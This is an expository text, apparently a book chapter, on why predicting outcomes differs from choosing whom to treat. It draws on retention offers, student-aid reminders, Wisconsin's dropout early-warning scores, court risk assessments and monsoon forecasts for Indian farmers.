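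A company can produce this ranking from ordinary customer records. The ranking doesn't show which customers the offer would keep, although it seems sensible because the customers most likely to leave have the most room to become more likely to stay. Here is an invented example with two groups.

| Group | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
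| High risk | 80% | 79% | 1 |
| Medium risk | 40% | 25% | 15 |

If the company has 100 offers and ranks customers by risk, it sends them all to the first group and keeps one customer. Sending them to the second group would have kept fifteen. A more accurate risk model would not help, because the risks in the table are already exact.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses two decisions to explain when a prediction is enough. One policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the first policymaker needs to know only the chance of rain. The second needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which even a perfect forecast cannot show.

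They express the difference in a formula. Let *z* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff:

dπ/dz = ∂π/∂z + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂z)

The term ∂π/∂*z* is the action's value if the outcome stays the same. Calculating it requires a prediction of *Y*, because an action such as carrying an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The rest of the formula multiplies the action's effect on the outcome by the value of that change. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂*Y*/∂*z* is zero and only the prediction matters. With a rain dance, ∂π/∂*z* is zero because the dance has no value unless it brings rain, so only its causal effect matters.

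Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 people a year receive under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. They trained a model on the earlier insurance claims of 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on 32,695 others. In that period, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

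In a simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients of median risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year. It also postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived. Prediction is enough here only because the researchers assume that the benefit to surviving patients is known and is no larger for risky patients than for others. Some indirect evidence supports this, since physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

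A retention offer involves both parts of the formula. Suppose each customer who stays is worth $200 and the offer is a $20 discount that everyone who stays will use. In the high-risk group, 100 offers keep one extra customer, worth $200, but 21 people use the discount, which costs $420, so the company loses $220. In the medium-risk group, the offers bring in $3,000 and cost $1,500. Among loyal customers, whose risk falls from 5% to 4%, 100 offers also keep one extra customer, but 96 people use the discount and the company loses $1,720. The company therefore needs to predict both the effect of the offer and who will stay without it.

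Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, train a model directly to rank customers by how much a retention offer would change their churn and later payments, minus the offer's cost. The model also determines how many offers to make. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this model were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

### Measuring the effect of an offer

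Statisticians define a treatment effect using two potential outcomes for each customer. *Y*(1) is 1 if the customer would stay after receiving the offer and 0 if not. *Y*(0) is 1 if the customer would stay without the offer and 0 if not. The treatment effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which is 1 for a customer who would stay only with the offer, 0 for one who would do the same either way, and −1 for one who would stay only without it.

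The company sees only one of the two outcomes, so it can never observe the effect on an individual. It can, however, estimate the average effect on customers with features *x*:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The offer raises the probability that a customer stays by an average of 0.01 in the high-risk group and 0.15 in the medium-risk group. An average of 0.15 could mean that the offer keeps 15 customers in 100 and drives none away, or that it keeps 20 and drives away 5.

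A company can rarely estimate these effects from its past records. If it has never made the offer, it has no data on *Y*(1). If it has, it probably chose the recipients by their risk of leaving. Suppose it sent offers to everyone in the high-risk group and nobody in the medium-risk group. Then 79% of recipients would leave, compared with 40% of other customers. The offer would seem to raise the risk of leaving by 39 percentage points, although it lowers that risk by 1.

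Statisticians call this confounding. Comparing customers with the same recorded features removes it only if those features capture everything that influenced both who received the offer and who left. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) cites large advertising experiments as evidence that some confounding is likely to remain.

A randomized trial solves the problem by choosing the recipients by lot. Apart from the offer, the two groups then differ only by chance, so their outcomes reveal the effect:

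τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

Here *T* is 1 for customers who received the offer and 0 for the others. With many features, however, few customers are exactly alike, so the company needs a model to pool similar ones.

One such model is the causal forest. It weights the trial's customers by their similarity to a new customer, as a random forest can weight past cases, but its trees split customers into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. It estimates the offer's effect on the new customer as the weighted average outcome among customers who received the offer minus the weighted average among those who didn't.

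The same trial can test targeting rules that nobody has used yet. Suppose a rule would select 30% of customers. Among the trial customers it would select, 75% of those who received the offer stayed. Among the other trial customers, 80% of those who did not receive the offer stayed. Under this rule, the company can expect 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 80% = 78.5% of its customers to stay. The test should use customers whose data was not used to build the rule.

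### Two trials of retention offers

Marketing researcher Eva Ascarza compared targeting by risk with targeting by response in *Retention Futility* (2018), using field experiments at two companies. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts. Ascarza used random forests to estimate how the effect of each offer depended on what the company knew about its customers beforehand.

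Targeting the customers most likely to respond reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting by risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn. The difference in results means that the customers at highest risk and those who responded best were not all the same people.

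*Ascarza's “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019) describes a comparison of the two rules based on simulations with data from both companies, which did not run the rules side by side. This is a sound way to use a randomized trial, but it only shows what would have happened with these offers and customers. A different offer might work well on customers who are about to leave. A company that changes its offer therefore needs to estimate the effects again, though it could keep the same model of who leaves without an offer.

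An earlier experiment shows that an offer meant to keep customers can make more of them leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied a campaign that encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers in the campaign left, compared with 6% in the control group. The message may have prompted customers to reconsider a contract they would otherwise have left alone. A risk model cannot predict this effect because it is trained only on what customers do without the message.

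Ascarza has since told media companies that they need a "prescriptive instead of predictive plan" (INMA, *Media companies are targeting the wrong readers with retention efforts*). In practice, that means testing the offer on a random sample of subscribers before deciding who else should get it.

### Reminders to renew student aid

US students must apply for federal financial aid again every year, and many miss the date by which colleges ask them to file. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 and the City University of New York tested reminders in 2017 and 2018 on more than 53,000 community-college students who had not yet renewed. The control group received the college's usual emails. The others also got a series of texts and emails with advice on how to file, warnings about losing money and offers of help.

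The reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) then asked in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* whom the colleges should remind if they could not remind everyone. They compared targeting rules on the 2017 data, in which half of the 25,167 students had received reminders.

One rule started with the students least likely to file without a reminder, and another with those most likely to. A third used a causal forest to find the students with the largest estimated effects. A fourth combined a forecast of who would file without a reminder with a simple model of the reminder's effect:

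log-odds of filing = α(x) + βT

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of filing. The function α(*x*) comes from the forecast, and β is a single number the trial has to estimate. If β is 0.3, a reminder raises a probability of 50% by 7.4 points, but one of 5% by only 1.6 points and one of 95% by 1.2. The rule therefore starts with students whose probability of filing is near 50%.

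The table shows the results of using early information about the students to choose half of them for reminders. The figures for a random half and for the students most likely to file are calculated from the other figures.

| Whom to remind | Share filing on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
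| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half most likely to file | about 41.4% | about 70% |
| The half with the largest effects, by the log-odds model | about 41.7% | about 75% |
| Everyone | about 43.4% | 100% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most was worse than choosing students at random. A text message is a weak prompt, and Athey and colleagues suggest that it works best on students who are already close to filing. Choosing students with the causal forest or the log-odds model was clearly better than chance. The failure of targeting by apparent need is more certain than the ranking of these two models, whose 95% confidence intervals, 60% to 77% and 67% to 84%, overlap.

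The causal forest had trouble because effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes. Suppose a trial has two groups of 400 students and sends reminders to half of each. Without a reminder, 20% of one group and 50% of the other would file, and reminders raise those rates by 4 and 9 percentage points. The estimated difference in filing rates without a reminder is 30 points on average, with a standard error of 4.5. The estimated difference in effects is 5 points on average, with a standard error of 6.5. The trial can easily show which group is more likely to file, but not which one the reminders help more.

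Across both years, the forest also exaggerated the differences between students, which were about 55% to 79% as large as it predicted. The log-odds model avoids much of this noise because it estimates very little from the trial. It depends instead on an assumption about how the effect varies with the probability of filing. That assumption happened to fit these data well, but it would have failed if, for example, the messages had worked mainly on students who had almost no chance of filing without them.

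Athey and colleagues examined this risk in simulations. The log-odds model did well when effects varied about as much as the forest had estimated or less, and the forest did best when they varied three times as much. A hybrid that used both the forecast and the forest's estimates came close to the better method in the first case and matched it in the second. Halving the number of students hurt the forest most when effects varied little.

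Some students had dropped out by the time the messages went out, and reminders had less effect on them. Dividing students by whether they were still enrolled separated large effects from small ones about as well as dividing them by the forest's estimates. But colleges did not have this information before the semester began, and even when they had it, the log-odds model did better than targeting by enrolment.

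Targeting had little practical value in this case. Messages cost little to send, and the researchers found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone from filing, so a college could remind everyone. Targeting would mostly have spared students some unhelpful messages. Targeting matters more when each contact takes a worker's time, as in the phone programme for mothers in India.

### When a biased score ranks people better

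The log-odds model still needed a trial, but many companies target people using outcome predictions alone. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that this can work because, as with routes, an error matters only if it changes the decision. A company can choose the right customers without knowing how large the effect on each one is.

Suppose an offer is worth making if it raises a customer's chance of staying by more than 1 percentage point, and the true effect on one customer is 3 points. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4 points will fall below 1 point 31% of the time, leading to the wrong decision. A biased estimate that averages 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 will fall below 1 point only 2% of the time. Bias is harmful when it moves the average estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. An estimate that averages 0 with a standard error of 0.5 leads to the wrong decision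 98% of the time, and more data would make it wrong even more often.

An outcome prediction doesn't estimate the effect of an offer or reminder, so it is very biased when used as an effect estimate, but it can still rank people usefully. Fernández-Loría and Provost give three conditions that favour using it: outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the company only needs to rank people. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, so if effects are very hard to estimate, even a moderate correlation can be enough.

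A short calculation shows how much correlation an outcome score needs. Suppose treatment effects average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the company selects half of its customers. If scores and effects are normally distributed, the average effect on the selected half is

6 + 0.8 × 3 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true effect. For an unbiased but noisy effect estimate, ρ is the square root of the factor *k* in the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 9 points, *k* is 9/(9 + 81), or 0.1, and ρ is 0.32.

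| Ranking by | ρ | Average effect on those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 6.0 |
| Noisy effect estimate | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| Outcome score | 0.40 | 7.0 |
| Effect estimate from ten times as much trial data | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Outcome score in the wrong order | −0.40 | 5.0 |

An outcome score that has a correlation of 0.4 with the effects is a better guide to whom to target than the noisy effect estimate. More trial data would reverse this result, because it would improve the effect estimate but cannot raise the correlation between outcomes and effects. A company that ranks people in the wrong order does worse than if it had chosen them at random, as happened in the test of reminding the students least likely to file.

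Fernández-Loría and Provost illustrate the argument with data from Criteo, an advertising company that showed ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained a causal tree to predict the ad's effect on purchases and other desired actions, and an ordinary decision tree to predict those actions among users who had not seen the ad. The causal tree had more than six times as much training data, but the ordinary tree was at least as good at choosing which users to show the ad, however many it selected. In these data, the features that predicted a purchase also predicted the effect of the ad.

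This comparison used single trees, which estimate effects crudely, so it does not show that outcome predictions would beat every causal method on the same data. The student experiment suggests that a forecast can be more useful as an input to a model of effects than as a replacement for one. Fernández-Loría and Provost also accept that outcome scores have done badly in customer retention, where offers can drive people away.

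Even with plenty of data, a model should be trained for the choice it will support. Fernández-Loría and colleagues studied playlists on the music service Spotify and found that, with more than half a billion observations, a model trained to choose the best treatment beat models trained to estimate treatment effects. This approach applies the idea of decision-focused learning to treatments.

A company cannot tell from past outcomes whether to target the people with the highest outcome scores first or those with the lowest. It was plausible to start with the students least likely to file or with those most likely to file, and Athey and colleagues learned which plan worked only from the trial. Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend randomized trials for evaluating targeting rules, including those based on outcome scores.

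Such a trial can be much smaller than one for training a detailed model of effects. In the student data, the reminders' effect was about 4 points on the half least likely to file and nearly 10 on the other half. A trial with 10,000 students would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 2 points, enough to detect a gap of this size most of the time. A company can then target people with the highest or lowest scores first, depending on which group responds more. If the offer has almost no effect on anyone, the trial will show that too, and even ranking people by an accurate score won't help.

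### Effect and need

Ranking people by treatment effect assumes that the same improvement is equally valuable for everyone. Athey and colleagues note that a planner may care more about students who are unlikely to file. The planner can give those students' outcomes more weight and maximize the weighted total. Reminders have an effect of about 4 points in the half less likely to file and about 10 points in the other half, so an extra filing from the less likely half would have to count about two and a half times as much before it was better to remind that half. The colleges could also use the estimates to find students for whom text messages do little and offer them a different kind of help.

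The same conflict arises in aid to poor households, where programmes usually select the people most in need. A 2025 study by Johannes Haushofer and colleagues compared targeting by need with targeting by effect for cash transfers in Kenya. They found that selecting households by poverty alone was generally not the best choice, even for a planner with a strong preference for helping the poorest. That result depends on how the planner weighs gains to different households, which a trial cannot determine.

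## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

For about a decade, Wisconsin told its schools which students were most likely to leave without a diploma. This was targeting by need, the rule that worked badly for student-aid reminders. The state's forecasts ranked students well, but it is still unclear whether they helped anyone graduate.

About 90% of Wisconsin's students finish high school within the expected four years, one of the highest rates in the United States. The gaps between groups are also among the largest. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's fact sheet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, about 6,000 students drop out each year, mostly in the last two years of high school. Warning signs typically appear in the middle grades, so in 2012 the department launched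 a system to look for them there.

### What the schools received

The system, known as DEWS, estimated the chance that a student in grades 6 to 9 would graduate on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists its main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test results, along with the student's school and demographic group. Every year, the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. For example, it trained the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

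Each student got a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 was supposed to mean that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. The system also calculated a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and attached a label:

- high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5
- low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5
- moderate risk otherwise

The department chose 78.5 to get a suitable number of students in each category, not by weighing costs as in the cost-loss rule.

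School staff could log in to a website to see the results. The website also rated each student's attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results separately. For example, a student who had missed more than 20 days got a high-risk rating for attendance. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* suggests that a school could respond to low attendance with a research-based programme to improve it. The department advised schools to start with the high-risk students but did not require them to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

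The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023. It told districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### How well the scores predicted

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 students in all, with outcomes up to 2021.

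| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Under 70% |

The labels clearly separate students by risk, but the low-risk group is so large that, on these rounded figures, it contains more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time. The high-risk group contains about half.

If we pick one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the graduate has the higher score about 80% of the time. However, the scores are poorly calibrated, because students graduated more often than their scores implied. The error differed between groups, so it also distorted the ranking of students, which a uniform error would not have done. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of about 35 and other students about 60. A school that started with the lowest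 scores would therefore reach White students before other students at equal risk. The department had built the system partly to narrow such gaps. It could have reduced this error by recalibrating the scores separately for each group.

### Estimating the effect of a label

Comparing graduation rates across labels would be confounded, because the system gave the high-risk label to students who were already at risk. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets a high-risk label, and one at 78.6 gets a moderate-risk label, though the two students are otherwise nearly alike. If the high-risk label leads schools to help students graduate, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

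Let *u* be the score plus its margin. The treatment effect at the cut-off is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

where *Y*(high) and *Y*(moderate) are the potential outcomes under the two labels, 1 for graduating on time and 0 for not. The researchers fitted one straight line to the graduation rates just below the cut-off and another to those just above it. The gap between the lines at 78.5 is the estimate of τ. They used only districts that logged in at least once a year, and tried three distances from the cut-off.

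| Students included | Number | Estimated effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 points | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Within 1 point (main estimate) | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| Within 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it roughly equals the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. If it applied to all high-risk students, about 340 more students in each year group would graduate on time. But all three intervals include zero, and the estimate halves when the comparison includes more students. The effect of moving from a low-risk to a moderate-risk label was smaller, at 2.2 points, and just as uncertain.

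The study started with 215,000 students, but fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the cut-off to count in the main estimate. That estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an effect would have to be about 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few school programmes could be expected to have an effect that large, so the result is weak evidence that the labels failed.

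The comparison also measures only the effect of the label. A counsellor who looked at the scores would treat students just on either side of the cut-off alike, and any help they both received would not show up in the estimate. A separate test for such wider effects was also inconclusive.

Later graduation figures also don't show whether the scores helped students graduate. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal* reports that a record 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25, after the system had closed. But most of those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when schools still received the scores.

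### What a student's school already reveals

A school could have found students at risk without individual risk scores. Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000 others. One used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, family incomes and spending per student. The other also used each student's own record. The table shows the 11% of students each model rated most at risk.

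| | School and district only | With individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 68% | 61% |
| Attendance rate | 91% | 88% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Male | 52.5% | 63% |

The individual records make the forecast more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for choosing whom to help. If support adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, it can have its full effect on anyone whose chance is below 95%. Both models identify such students, so the number of extra graduates would be the same.

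This assumes that support helps both groups equally. Suppose instead that it helps one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. There are 39 such students in every 100 chosen using individual records and 32 in every 100 chosen based on their school, so support would produce 4.9 extra on-time graduates in the first group and 4.0 in the second. Individual records would then be worth having. But the students chosen based on their school have better attendance and test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and easier to help. As with the reminders, only a trial could show which group gains more.

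Choosing by school works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and over 90% of students in those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City.

A school-level forecast is cheap and available as soon as a child enrols. It also suits remedies that individual scores cannot target, such as smaller classes. Its main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools. For about 10% of the students in the test, the individual model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school model did not place them in its high-risk group.

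### Why a warning might change little

A label can raise graduation rates only if staff see it and act differently because of it, and the change helps students graduate. In a hypothetical example, staff see 70% of the labels, change their plans for 30% of those students, and provide support that raises the chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. The label's average effect is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10, or 2.1 percentage points. An effect of this size lies well inside the confidence interval for Wisconsin.

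Lack of use is at most part of the explanation. About two thirds of districts logged in each year from 2018 to 2021, and larger districts and those with lower graduation rates did so more often. The main estimate already leaves out districts that did not log in every year. However, a login shows only that someone in the district opened the website, and a single visit was enough to download every student's score.

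Staff may also have already known who was struggling. Much of the information in a score comes from the schools, and a teacher can notice without a model that a student is absent every Monday. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that this is why the small rural districts, where teachers know their students personally, used the system less. Schools could test this explanation by having teachers rank their students before they see the scores. If the teachers' rankings mostly matched the scores, the scores would add little to what teachers already know.

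Another possible explanation is that educators lack the resources and instructions to act on the warnings. A counsellor with a full schedule cannot do much with a longer list of names. Perdomo and colleagues think such a shortage is plausibly part of the explanation, but say that finding out would take a closer study of educators at work.

Finally, the support itself may not work. The researchers conclude that identifying the students is easy, so the main obstacle is finding interventions that reliably change their lives. Their data support the claim about identification better than the claim about interventions. There are no records of which students got tutoring, counselling or nothing, so nobody can tell whether the support failed or students never received it.

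### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Virginia's courts record their decisions, so we know that officials there acted on a risk score. The state began using the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under its guidelines. Legislators wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk of reoffending to probation or another lighter sentence. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

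Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases. The rate varied widely among judges. Their earlier brief (2018) reports that the strictest judges diverted only about 20% of low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

The recommendation influenced sentences. Defendants who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet when Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the score's introduction, using ineligible defendants as a control group, they found no net change in the share locked up or in sentence length. Judges had become more lenient towards defendants with low scores and harsher towards those with high ones.

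The estimated effect was a rise of about 1 percentage point in the share of defendants convicted of another felony within three years. That share should have fallen if the courts were now locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones.

Part of the reason is that judges and the score treated young people differently. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. Courts have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for leniency, because young people seem less to blame for their actions. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points for defendants under 23, relative to older ones, but it rose by 4 points.

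A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may agree entirely with the forecast. The judge is weighing blame as well as risk, and so has a different objective from the one behind the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that strict compliance with the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how much weight youth should have in sentencing.

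Several judges also told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge's career than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. In Kentucky, where voters elect judges, a 2011 law made release without a cash bond the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead, it rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the law.

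The scores were also weak forecasts. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, which limits what any judge could have gained by following the scores.

### The case for early warnings

Supporters of early-warning systems can point out that the systems cost little to run, so they can be worthwhile even if they keep only a few more students in school. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, by the Wisconsin system's designer, Jared Knowles, stresses that the predictions need only the administrative records that schools must already keep. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that such systems can find patterns that school leaders miss, and that small districts with too few past students to train a model can use data from other districts.

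Warnings may also work better when they come with a plan. In 2014, the US Department of Education began a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Half of the schools, chosen at random, adopted the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, which combines warnings with a procedure for choosing support and checking on progress. After a year, fewer students in those schools were chronically absent. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that students also failed fewer courses, but Perdomo and colleagues mention only the improvement in attendance. They report similar conclusions from a two-year trial in 41 schools.

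These results are more encouraging than Wisconsin's because they come from randomized trials. Many of the schools struggled to put the system into practice, so it might have achieved more with a smoother introduction. One or two years is too short to show whether more students graduate. The trials also do not show how much the predictions contributed, because schools received the warnings and the procedure together. A trial could separate the effects of predictions and support by giving some schools scores, others money for support, others both and the rest neither.

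*Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) examined how Wisconsin's scores might be combined with the same kind of procedure. Combining them would have addressed the lack of guidance, but not a lack of money.

### When better prediction is worth buying

A school district with some money to spare could buy better predictions or help more students. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

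PAR = (gain from helping slightly more people) / (gain from slightly better prediction)

A ratio of 3 means that a small increase in the number of people helped does three times as much good as a small improvement in prediction. The planner should therefore help more people unless doing so costs more than three times as much.

Perdomo first considers a planner who ranks people by how much they are likely to gain. Let α be the share of people the programme has places for and γ the correlation between predicted and actual gains. If gains are normally distributed and places are scarce, the ratio is roughly γ/α. A programme with places for 5% of people and a correlation of 0.3 has a ratio of about 6. So even when predictions explain only 9% of the variation in gains, adding places can be a better use of money than improving the predictions.

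Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapt the ratio to programmes like Wisconsin's, which look for the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of those people the programme finds. In an invented example based on their formula, a school wants to find the 100 students with the worst prospects in a grade of 1,000, and its counsellors can see 100 students. The school could improve its predictions, raising *R*² by 0.05, or pay for 50 more meetings.

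| Current *R*² | Found now | Found with better predictions | Found with 50 more meetings | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 32 | 39 | about 3 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 100 | 97 | 0.8 |

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort", meaning that improving it helps most when the school knows either nothing about its students or almost everything. In between, extra meetings find more students than better predictions do. The researchers prove that small increases in capacity help more than equally small increases in *R*² whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the programme has no more places than there are people in the target group. Existing systems typically explain about 20% of the variation, which puts them in this range. The same pattern appeared in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, some of whom faced long-term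 unemployment, and the advantage of extra capacity was even greater for larger expansions.

Costs can still change which option is better. In the middle row of the table, if the 50 meetings cost $5,000 and the better predictions cost $2,500, each additional student found costs about $510 with more meetings and $800 with better predictions. If the predictions cost only $1,000, they would be the cheaper option, at about $320 per student. A new algorithm may be that cheap, but Perdomo notes that improving predictions about people usually means collecting more data on them, through surveys or tests that cost money and intrude on their privacy.

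The ratio also assumes that help does no harm. An unnecessary meeting with a counsellor only wastes an hour. But when help can injure people, as an invasive medical test can, better prediction is valuable because it spares those who don't need it.

Finding students is useful only if the school can help them. If support raises each at-risk student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the 50 extra meetings in the middle row lead to about 0.5 more graduates among the 100 students most at risk, and the better predictions lead to about 0.15 more. Doubling the effect of support to 10 points would add about 1.5 graduates among the 29 students the school already finds.

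## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

An Indian farmer who relies on rain has to decide which crops to plant, when, and on how much land before knowing when the monsoon's lasting rains will begin. The first showers are an unreliable sign because a long dry spell can follow them and kill the seedlings. The farmer must then sow again or lose the crop. Waiting to sow reduces this risk but shortens the growing season.

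*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) uses Indian crop yields from 1997 to 2022 to estimate how much a late monsoon reduces harvests. When the monsoon arrives three weeks late, rice yields fall by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. The losses are similar when total rainfall is held fixed. A farmer who expects early rain therefore has good reason to plant more, especially cotton, which is grown to sell.

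### A trial in 250 villages

In 2022, Burlig and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 250 villages in the southern Indian state of Telangana and recorded what farmers did with a forecast of the monsoon's start. They offered the forecast to farmers in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50. Farmers in the other 100 villages were the control group.

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. It is available about a month before the rains, early enough for a farmer to choose a different crop. It would have been within a week of the actual start in 37 of 50 past years. India's official forecast at the time predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. That date is almost uncorrelated with the start of the rains elsewhere.

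To measure farmers' beliefs about when the monsoon would arrive, interviewers gave each farmer ten beans and a calendar divided into periods of about two weeks. The farmer first placed one bean for each of the past ten years on the period when the monsoon had arrived, then rearranged the beans to show what they expected this year. Three beans on one period meant a 30% chance that the monsoon would arrive then, so each farmer had in effect made a probabilistic forecast.

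The Potsdam forecast was for an average year, with the first rain between June 11 and 19, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after June 29. It proved correct. When the interviewers repeated the exercise in June, the estimates of farmers in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the actual start than those of farmers in the control group, with an average error of about seven days instead of ten.

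### Why some farmers planted more and others less

Farmers who learned of the forecast shifted their expectations only part of the way towards it, as we would expect if they combined it with what they already believed. The weights follow the same formula as shrinkage, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, so the less sure a farmer is of their own estimate, the more weight the forecast gets. For example, if a forecast of June 15 gets a quarter of the weight, a farmer who expected rain on June 3 now expects it on June 6, which is bad news. A farmer who expected it on June 27 now expects it on June 24, which is good news.

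Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into thirds by their prior expectations and compared each third with control farmers who had similar expectations.

| Effect of the forecast | Expected early rain | Expected average timing | Expected late rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Share growing a cash crop (percentage points) | +1.5 | +4.5 | +17.1 |
| Spending on seed, fertilizer, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
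| Share owning a business outside farming (percentage points) | +6 | +1 | −5 |

The first and last groups clearly responded differently in land, cash crops and spending. Some of the individual figures are less certain, and the 9% cut in spending could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to split the farmers into two groups, but about 40% of the farmers had expected a date inside the forecast range. Other ways of grouping the farmers gave similar results.

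The effects on planting mostly cancelled out when averaged over all farmers, so researchers who had not asked about farmers' beliefs beforehand could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. The pattern also depends on the year, because a forecast of a very late monsoon would have been bad news for nearly everyone.

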